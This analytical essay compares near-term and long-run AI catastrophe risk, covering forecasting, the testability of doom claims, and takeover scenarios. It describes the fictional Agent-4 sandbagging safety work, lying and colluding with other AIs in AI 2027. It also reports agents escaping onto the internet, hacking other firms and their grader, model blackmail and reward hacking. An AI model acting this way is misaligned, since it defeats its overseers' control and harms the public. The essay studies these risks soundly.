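# Near-term and long-run AI catastrophe: comparing time scales and testing long-horizon claims

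## What "near-term" and "long-run" mean for AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is a global disaster caused by artificial intelligence or by people using it. Researchers describe several ways one could happen. AI systems might pursue goals that nobody intended and take power from their makers. A small group might use AI to kill large numbers of people or seize control of a state. Or people might gradually hand over decisions to AI until they no longer control their own societies. The proposed dates range from the next three years to later centuries, and some outcomes, such as a regime that nobody can ever remove, might last for millions of years. The dates affect, among other things, whether anyone can check a forecast in time to learn from it and whether people now alive have reason to act on it.

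A near-term risk is one whose harm people expect within about ten years. A long-run risk is one whose harm, or whose worst effects, they expect decades or more from now. Many authors, however, have used "near-term" for anything today's software does and "long-term" for anything machines smarter than people might do. This caused little trouble for years because such machines seemed far off.

### How two camps formed, and how the dates moved

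In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good and other early researchers expected AI to reach human-level thinking soon. When it did not, most of the field turned to narrow systems for single tasks, and many came to fear that talking about general intelligence would make them less respectable. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces two factions to this history. "Presentists" want attention on existing and near-term AI, while "futurists" want it on radically transformative future AI. Their dispute intensified in the mid-2010s, when deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was bringing AI into clinics and cars, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had drawn wide attention to the idea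 that machines far smarter than humans could kill everyone.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) described two camps. One held that superintelligent machines "may be decades or centuries away" but could do so much damage that work should start at once. The other thought this fear premature, and some of its members called it a distraction from harms already under way. Baum wanted both camps to work on the problems they shared, such as harmful side effects. A drone built to kill terrorists may also kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade stocks may attack people. In each case the machine does harm while pursuing the goal its builders gave it, so research on side effects is useful to both camps.

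In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) distinguished short-term issues, which were "immediate or imminent challenges" such as privacy and algorithmic bias, from less certain longer-term issues, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They thought it a mistake to treat the two as disconnected, since policies and research directions chosen now could change outcomes much later. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), wrote of an "alleged gulf" between the two.

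The expected dates then moved closer. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that as late as 2021, people tended to measure the time to the critical breakthrough in decades. The most respected analysis of the period, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, put the median about thirty years away. By 2024 many estimates had dropped below ten years. Häggström argued that calling something "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade "invites confusion", and he proposed giving up the term.

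"Short" and "long" timelines changed meaning in the same way. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that a short timeline meant ten to twenty years before ChatGPT. Many defenders of long timelines now expect ten to twenty years. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the lecture extracts in Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant by takeover that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth and that no person could stop them.

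Häggström's objection is sound when "long-term" describes the arrival of very capable AI, at least among people who accept the shorter estimates. He notes that the estimates get shorter as one gets closer to Silicon Valley. His objection is weaker when "long-term" describes how long consequences last, and philosophers use the word for even longer periods. Eric Schwitzgebel stresses in *Against Longtermism* (2022) that Ord's "longterm future" means millions of years.

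### Four dimensions under one label

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared existing definitions of the two terms and found that they mixed four different things: capability (how advanced the AI system is), impact (how far ahead its effects on society lie), certainty (how well people understand the problem, as opposed to speculating about it), and extremity (how large the harm could be). All four are matters of degree, and only capability and impact concern time. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as reasons people have for choosing one problem over another.

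Authors could switch dimensions within a single definition. In a 2017 career guide, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by impact, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly with much more advanced AI. Switching dimensions also confused disputes. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued about timing when he answered Bostrom, whose case rested on the size of the harm. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed that superintelligence was close.

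AI can be near-term in capability but long-run in its effects, most clearly when old technology does lasting harm. Courts in the United States have used software to rate offenders, and in 2016 journalists reported racial bias in the ratings, with harsher sentences for Black defendants. A long sentence also costs a family an income, and that loss can affect the children later in life. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current systems might have irreversible consequences for inequality, and raise the same worry about changing norms of privacy. Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* adds technological unemployment and the growing power of technology companies, and warns that the combination could "lock in much more extreme global inequality". (Lock-in is a state of the world that becomes practically impossible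 to reverse.) Both works raise this as a possibility and do not try to estimate its likelihood. Baum thought present cases of racial bias might have little effect in the long term.

| Dimension | Biased court software | AI takeover within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Simple, in use for years | Far beyond today's systems |
| Impact | Begins now, may reach later generations | Begins within three years, may never end |
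| Certainty | Bias documented, lasting effects unknown | Heavily disputed |
| Extremity | Grave for the people sentenced | Up to human extinction |

In 2016, the second row of the right-hand column would have read "decades or centuries", and the whole column would have looked long-term. That label worked while advanced capability and distant impact went together, but people who share Christiano's view no longer think they do. A two-way split also obscures the period in between. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted more work on the next five to ten years, which belonged to neither camp in 2020 and is when many forecasters now expect the most dangerous events.

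### AGI, catastrophe and hazard rate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work. The exact bar varies between surveys, and by 2026 people disagreed about whether AI had already cleared it. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that the evidence clearly showed it had. A reply on Gary Marcus's Substack, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objected that people had redefined AGI, first as the ability to do much economically useful work and then as high scores on benchmarks. Ord's Forethought essay compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan for the cloud from below, but once the mist thickens around them, they can't say at which step they entered it. For planning, Ord prefers to date "transformative AI" by its consequences,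 such as when AI could take over if its goals were wrong, has put half of all people permanently out of work, or has doubled the pace of technological progress.

The main surveys count an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than one in ten people worldwide within five years. With a world population above eight billion, that means more than 800 million deaths. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs several of these surveys, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that his team asked about such events separately from extinction. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander found it unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

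Other studies set the threshold for catastrophe far lower. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 800 in deaths alone, so the MIT percentages and those of the other surveys refer to different events.

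An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. Extinction alone is not an adequate definition. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually end whatever anyone does, so only a premature end can count. A definition limited to extinction would also miss a permanent tyranny under which people might survive for ages. Forecasters need a definition they can score predictions against, and Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute, posting as Jhrosenberg on the Effective Altruism Forum, set out one attempt. It counts extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100 and keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This wording is exact, but nobody could confirm such a collapse for a million years,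 and it excludes a rich and populous dictatorship that lasts just as long.

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. If the rate *h* stays constant, the chance that the event happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A hazard of 1% a year gives just under 10% over ten years and 63% over a century, so such a risk is hard to classify as either near-term or long-run. Christiano put the chance of takeover in the coming year nearer to 10% than to 1% in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). A constant hazard of 10% would give 27% over three years, but real hazards change. The true total is higher if AI grows more capable each year while safeguards do not improve, and lower if safeguards catch up.

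### Five dates for one risk

Prunkl and Whittlestone's sense of "impact" is still too broad. A harm that starts tomorrow and lasts for centuries has a long-term impact, but so does one that starts in thirty years and fades within a year. A more useful description of a risk would specify when the capability arrives, when harm begins, when the harm becomes irreversible, how long it lasts, and when preparation must start.

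People tend to overlook the date when an AI catastrophe becomes irreversible. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that forecasters should try to predict the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to do much about it. That day may come years before any AI is visibly in charge. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that the opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to overcome.

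A hypothetical example shows how the dates can fall. Suppose that in 2028 AI systems become able to handle purchasing, lending and hiring for large companies at a fraction of what managers cost. Companies adopt them, profits and tax receipts rise, and the managers who knew the work retire. By 2032 no government could remove the systems without causing a depression, and no party proposes to. Nobody is harmed until 2046, when the systems start to divert credit, land and electricity from what people need towards their own expansion, and voters discover that they can't stop it. How long this lasts depends on whether anything else can stop it. If the systems also run the police and the courts, it could last indefinitely.

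Now suppose the remedy is a law that reserves certain decisions for people, along with enough trained staff to make them, and that setting this up has a lead time of five years. The law has to work before 2032, so preparation must start by 2027, a year before the capability exists and nineteen years before anyone is hurt. This is a long-run risk if judged by when the harm begins, but work on it must start almost immediately.

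The time between capability, harm and irreversibility depends on the kind of risk. In a decisive risk, a single abrupt event such as a takeover does the damage, and all three might occur within months of each other. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms add up until society cannot recover. The three then spread over decades, and there may be no single day of no return. Kokotajlo allows that people might lose control gradually over several years, and that this might already have begun. In that case, every remedy becomes harder as irreversibility sets in, but starting late still helps to some extent.

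Nobody knows these dates in advance, so subtracting the lead time from a best guess is not enough to decide when to start a project. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years away. A five-year project timed to finish by that median would start in 2033 and have an even chance of finishing too late. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. A book that he starts now will therefore probably be in time.

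In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to foresee what form it will take, and the more likely early work is to address the wrong problem. But he also noted that some research has to go through many stages in order, which he called serial depth, and that extra people cannot make up for a late start on it. The Trust & Technology Initiative essay describes a similar problem, the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to predict before it matures, and by the time they are clear, it is often too late to change them. The essay suggests studying effects five to fifteen years ahead as a compromise. In 2014 Ord was working with survey medians that left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI, and he thought that specific research done then might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.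 His own median is now twelve years away, which makes the case for waiting much weaker.

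## Why long-horizon claims are hard to test

A long-horizon claim concerns an outcome that nobody can check for ten years or more. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, believes that some of the most important questions about AI will stay open until the answers are useless. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), an essay for TIME, he gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, and he expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide whether that happens. He does not claim that the estimate is precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he doubts anyone will settle before it is too late to change course.

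### Late answers, missing judges and no precedent

Forecasters say a question resolves when someone can judge the answer right or wrong. If Irving is right about the timing, the decisive actions come before about 2036, and a forecast for 2100 resolves 64 years after that. A claim with no date may never resolve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A page on the book's website, *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, says only that such AI will arrive "eventually (we don't know when)". *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, is slightly more definite. It says MIRI's staff would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, so the absence of such AI might not surprise them even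 moderately until the mid-2040s.

An existential catastrophe can also happen only once, whereas people normally judge a forecaster over many events. Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) who puts the chance of a ceasefire at 17%. The number is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of them happened. A single outcome can't show that a 30% forecast of extinction from AI was wrong, but it can favour one forecast over another. If humanity survives, the odds shift by about 1.4 to 1 towards a 1% forecast of extinction over a 30% forecast, because the two implied a 99% and a 70% chance of survival.

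If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. One example is a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Users put the chance at 5% in March 2026, about three points of it from AI, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Bets have the same problem. A person who expects doom by 2035 gains nothing from winning afterwards, so they have to be paid first and repay the money if the world survives. The terms then depend heavily on how much two strangers trust each other. On the Effective Altruism Forum, two people discussing *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) tried to agree on such a bet. One suggested taking $1,000 in 2026 and repaying $2,000, adjusted for interest, in 2035. The other wanted 2.56 times his stake, because he expected shares to grow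 by 7.5% a year and saw a 25% risk that the borrower would never repay him.

Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of past cases from which they calculate a rate. The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday, a sum anyone could repeat. But people do not agree on which cases to count for extinction by AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) lists some that others have tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. These cases offer little evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would not help either. The blogger titotal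 observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the trend would probably give a very low risk, but for current technology, not the kind people fear.

Estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely because there is no agreed starting point. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) notes that 1,321 AI researchers answered one survey question about this risk with figures from 0% to 100%. He put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably agree because they learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself.

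A forecast can also change what it predicts. If astronomers warn that a large asteroid will hit Earth and governments divert it, the warning was correct and useful even though no impact follows. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can avoid this problem by estimating the risk as if nobody would act. Nobody can do that for AI, because it exists only if people build it, and its makers try to improve their control over it simply to sell a better product.

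A single probability can hide how much the risk depends on policy. One forecaster might give catastrophe a 30% chance if governments do nothing and a 5% chance if they regulate, and think regulation 60% likely, which gives an overall probability of 15%. Another might also say 15% but believe that regulation makes no difference. The two would advise a minister differently on whether to regulate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that estimates may disagree because they rest on different assumptions about safeguards, institutions or uses of AI, so a probability is informative only when those assumptions are clear.

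A forecast that rests on an assumption can't be tested if the assumption turns out to be false. In his interview with Patel, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, provided nobody slows development. If developers do slow down and no such system appears by November 2027, the outcome won't show whether he was right.

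### How little quiet years prove

Each year without a catastrophe is evidence against the pessimists, but often very weak evidence. If one person gives an event probability *p* over some period, another gives it *q*, and the event does not happen, the odds shift towards the second person by a factor of (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*).

In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a sceptical group gave 0.12%. If the hazard rate is constant over the 74 years from the end of 2026, these figures imply annual risks of about 0.3% and 0.0016%. The probability of five years without such a catastrophe is then about 98.5% on the worried group's estimate and about 99.99% on the sceptics'. These probabilities are so close that, after five such years, an observer who began undecided between the groups would be only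 50.4% confident in the sceptics.

| Forecast of catastrophe | Quiet period | Shift towards the sceptics | Confidence in the sceptics, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% by 2100 | 5 years | 1.015 to 1 | 50.4% |
| 20% by 2100 | 20 years | 1.06 to 1 | 51.5% |
| 20% by 2100 | All 74 years | 1.25 to 1 | 55.5% |
| 50% within three years | 3 years | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |

Assuming a hazard rate that varies over time does not make the test much stronger. If the worried group expects half of its 20% risk to fall in the next ten years, ten quiet years would shift the odds against it by 1.11 to 1, compared with 1.03 to 1 at a constant rate. However the risk is spread over time, the total shift against the group cannot exceed 1.25 to 1, because it already gives an 80% chance of no catastrophe. If anyone survived a catastrophe to make the comparison, the odds would shift in the group's favour by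 about 167 to 1.

Short-range forecasts of high risk face a much harder test. If someone gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within three years and none occurs, the evidence counts 2 to 1 against them, compared with someone who thought it nearly impossible. By the same comparison, a year of unslowed development without a system like the one Christiano described would count 1.5 to 1 against him. If a forecaster gave a one-in-three warning every year for five years and nothing happened, the ratio would be about 7.6 to 1. People who warn of disaster within a few years therefore risk their reputations in a way that people who spread a modest risk over a century do not.

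### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will acquire preferences alien to ours and will eventually kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, respond that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should also predict something about systems that exist now. They do not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they call a theory that makes no testable predictions about current systems "functionally unfalsifiable", which is a more basic problem than slow evidence.

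It is fair to expect near-term predictions from anyone who is confident in a long-horizon claim. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can say where to point a telescope next month, and people would be right to distrust one who could not. But a claim can be meaningful without such predictions. If superhuman AI ran for a century while people flourished, Yudkowsky and Soares would plainly have been wrong. That evidence would come late, which does not make their thesis empty or false, but does make it hard to see how anyone could already justify the confidence of 95% or more that the Cosmos Institute essay attributes to Yudkowsky.

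Barnett and colleagues argue that the book offers almost no evidence of the required kind. Its main chapter on misaligned motives contains a dialogue between two aliens and stories about an imaginary company, but hardly any experiments. The online appendix does list real misbehaviour, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that such cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that antisemitism, flattery and cheating are human failings, and that most chatbots rarely show them.

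Barnett and colleagues add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give this little weight because companies trained the chatbots to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare that reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence. The comparison works against treating friendly behaviour as no evidence at all, because if blackmail counts in favour of alien drives, good behaviour must count against them to some degree. But the chatbots, unlike the colleague, were trained to appear friendly, which makes their friendliness less informative.

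The claim that people rarely catch AI misbehaving now looks wrong. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that AI agents at OpenAI broke out onto the internet and by July 2026 were hacking other companies, and that swarms of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This behaviour falls well short of a plot to kill everyone, and it does not settle whether the drives behind it are alien. A commenter on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay recalls a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Researchers knew before MIRI existed that AI exploits badly designed rewards, so further examples do not favour MIRI's theory over others.

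The dispute over trial and error matters more for testing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers get only one try, because every method has to be in place before an AI becomes strong enough to win a fight with humanity. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp threshold. They note that Microsoft is already hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range in which people can find and correct faults. Developers did make language models far more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That record shows that trial and error works on faults that appear in weaker systems, but not that every dangerous fault will appear early. Reed reports that Irving made much the same distinction in a 2026 interview, saying that companies' plans might work but that all the evidence for them comes from models that remain below human level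 in important respects.

Getting better evidence may itself be dangerous. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis directly unless they are already confident it is false. Even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI. They therefore asked what a mathematical model would need to evaluate the common argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction.

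Such a model must let the AI take almost anything apart for resources, and extinction must be a possible result. It must also give the AI some realistic way round its restrictions, such as copying itself or manipulating other agents. It cannot simply label one action "help" and another "harm". Yet it must stay simple enough for experts to prove which strategy is close to the best. A boat-racing video game lacks most of these features, and the real world is far too complicated for such a proof. Kovarik and colleagues take no side on the hypothesis, but they warn that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real.

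Defenders of the doom case also reply that people can sometimes predict an end state better than the path to it. A spectator who cannot foresee a strong chess program's moves can be nearly certain that it will beat a human. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is about one in a billion billion. Defenders are right that a theory of doom need not predict every step. But the confidence in both examples comes from observing a great many earlier games or atoms. Nobody has watched even one superhuman AI reach its end state, so the examples don't explain why anyone should trust this particular prediction.

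Forecasts of safety have a similar weakness. Someone who expects AI to stay controllable as it surpasses people also relies on evidence from weaker systems, and may make the same predictions as a pessimist for the next five years, so the charge of unfalsifiability applies to both. But a prediction of catastrophe with no date is harder to refute than a prediction that AI will never cause one, because a single catastrophe would disprove the latter and no number of quiet years can disprove the former. Barnett and colleagues' charge is therefore strongest against predictions of doom that are both undated and nearly certain, and much weaker against Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year.

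### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor want more from a forecast than a number and a date. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of AI models, is legitimate only if it gives them reasons they could accept. A probability counts as such a reason only if someone can explain where it came from. They identify three possible sources: past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

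They are right that the first two are missing. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. For AI, some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level systems would need by comparing them with the brain. Their estimates rest on shakier assumptions and do not address the risk of losing control. Past cases and theory can inform a judgement about AI, but they are not enough to calculate a probability.

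The remaining method is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Even so, the probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 given by a fairly pessimistic AI expert and a fairly optimistic superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the written explanations contained much the same speculation that anyone might offer.

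Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that the alternative to numbers is vague words. "Negligible" is a forecast too, and readers interpret such words very differently. She described how Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasters can update their numbers well as news arrives, but the question resolved within about eleven weeks, so it avoided most of the obstacles that a forecast for 2100 faces.

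Numbers also let people find contradictions in a forecast long before any outcome, as one of Hickman's examples shows by accident. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting estimate. No one could have found this mistake if the sceptic had used vague words, but a consistent set of numbers can still be wrong about the world.

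Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record cannot show which forecasters to trust. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event. Another also knows the true probabilities but never reports less than 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score, a judge would need about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. The judge would need about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration.

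Their totals are large because the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under either score. Organisers could run such a test on bridge collapses or coups. It would show who exaggerates rare dangers in general, but someone who estimates the risk of bridge collapses well may still estimate AI risk badly. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that exaggeration is undetectable, but their objection about the missing reference class still holds.

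Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, for two reasons. People who believe AI is powerful are drawn into the field, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster might report a higher figure to be safe. The first reason is plausible, but the second is weaker, because a forecaster torn equally between 0.1% and 10% should report about 5%, the average of the two. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof.

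Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion rests mostly on that burden. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions would raise it, and that good policies should also work if the risk is high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws a comparison with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers warned of disaster without large trials to support them. Officials must often work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Irving admits that his own 50% estimate is rough but still wants a pause in AI development now. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates can never justify that kind of policy.

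## Scenarios of sudden and gradual loss of human control

Some researchers describe the steps by which people could lose control of AI instead of giving a probability. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which a race to automate AI research ends with an AI killing almost everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns of a quicker and less final disaster. He fears that a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might take over the internet.

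Others describe slower routes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many small harms could weaken society until a single shock makes it collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how the economy, culture and states could gradually stop depending on people, even without a sudden failure.

| Date | Takeover after a research race | Botnet across the internet | Accumulating harms | Gradual disempowerment |
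|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives | March to September 2027 | March to September 2027 | Much of it is already here | When AI outcompetes people at most work |
| Harm begins | Mid-2030 | As the botnet spreads | Already, on a small scale | Perhaps after years of prosperity |
| Harm becomes irreversible | About the end of 2027 | Amodei does not say that it would | When a shock hits a weakened society | Bit by bit, with no clear day |
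| How long it lasts | For good | Unknown | For good | For good |
| Preparation must start | Well before October 2027 | At once | While society can still absorb shocks | While institutions still need people |

Only the two sudden scenarios have dates specific enough to be proved wrong as time passes. Their timelines overlap, since Amodei's window of six to twelve months from September 2026 covers the part of 2027 when the fictional company in *AI 2027* goes from having a superhuman programmer to having a superhuman AI researcher. The last row of the table is an inference from the other four because the sources give no lead times for their remedies.

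The loss of control in that story is more sudden than the harm. People lose their last realistic chance to keep control about three months after the dangerous system arrives, but the mass killing comes two and a half years later. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the point of no return could come long before any visible takeover. In his scenario, diseases disappear and incomes rise during the time in between, and most people conclude that the pessimists were wrong.

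### A race to automate AI research

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the world as it was in early 2025 and repeatedly asked what would happen next. They started over many times until they had a story they found plausible. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent.

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its system Agent-1 makes the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. Agent-2 triples the normal pace in January 2027, and China steals a copy in February, which heightens the sense of an arms race. Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Progress is still only four times faster than normal, because research needs more than code. In September, Agent-4 surpasses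 every human at AI research itself, and the company makes a year of ordinary algorithmic progress each week.

Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a few subjects with checkable answers, it rewarded claims that only looked honest as much as honest ones. Agent-4 does not try to escape, because it has more to gain from staying trusted and designing its own successor. Its makers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves some of their safety work, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing that work badly on purpose.

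In October 2027 someone leaks the memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives has to choose between shelving Agent-4 and keeping a two-month lead over China. It votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December cabinet members and military leaders are consulting Agent-5, and almost everyone with access spends hours a day with it. In the story, this is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

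In the race ending of AI 2027, the American AI Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their own country's military during 2028 that the other country is building terrible weapons. Both countries set up special zones where AI plans the factories and most regulations do not apply, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a single new system replaces them both, but that system secretly serves their goals instead of humanity's. In mid-2030 it kills people with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expanding factories.

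The more hopeful ending diverges when two of the same committee's ten members vote differently, resulting in a 6–4 decision to slow down. Researchers cut the private link between Agent-4's copies, question them separately and catch them in contradictory lies, which is enough to get Agent-4 shut down.

The early steps have the most support. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The later steps have much less. A system trained in this way would have to keep a hidden aim for years, pass it on to a successor and outwit two governments. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of the story guesswork. Even if its predictions for 2025 and 2026 turned out mostly right, that would do little to support its account of 2029. They also say it is very plausible that nobody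 would catch a system like Agent-4, in which case the leak and the vote would not happen.

### Systems that span the globe

Amodei based his warning on the break-out at OpenAI, in which agents under test hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. He writes that the agents attacked targets without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could have been catastrophic. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

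This could happen only if the agents' abilities grew faster than developers could correct their behaviour, a swarm got loose, and the owners of the hijacked machines failed to remove it. Agents have already got loose several times. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports that three Anthropic models hacked into three other organisations during tests, and that Meta described a similar case in August. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are weaker evidence about ordinary use because people had switched off some of the guardrails.

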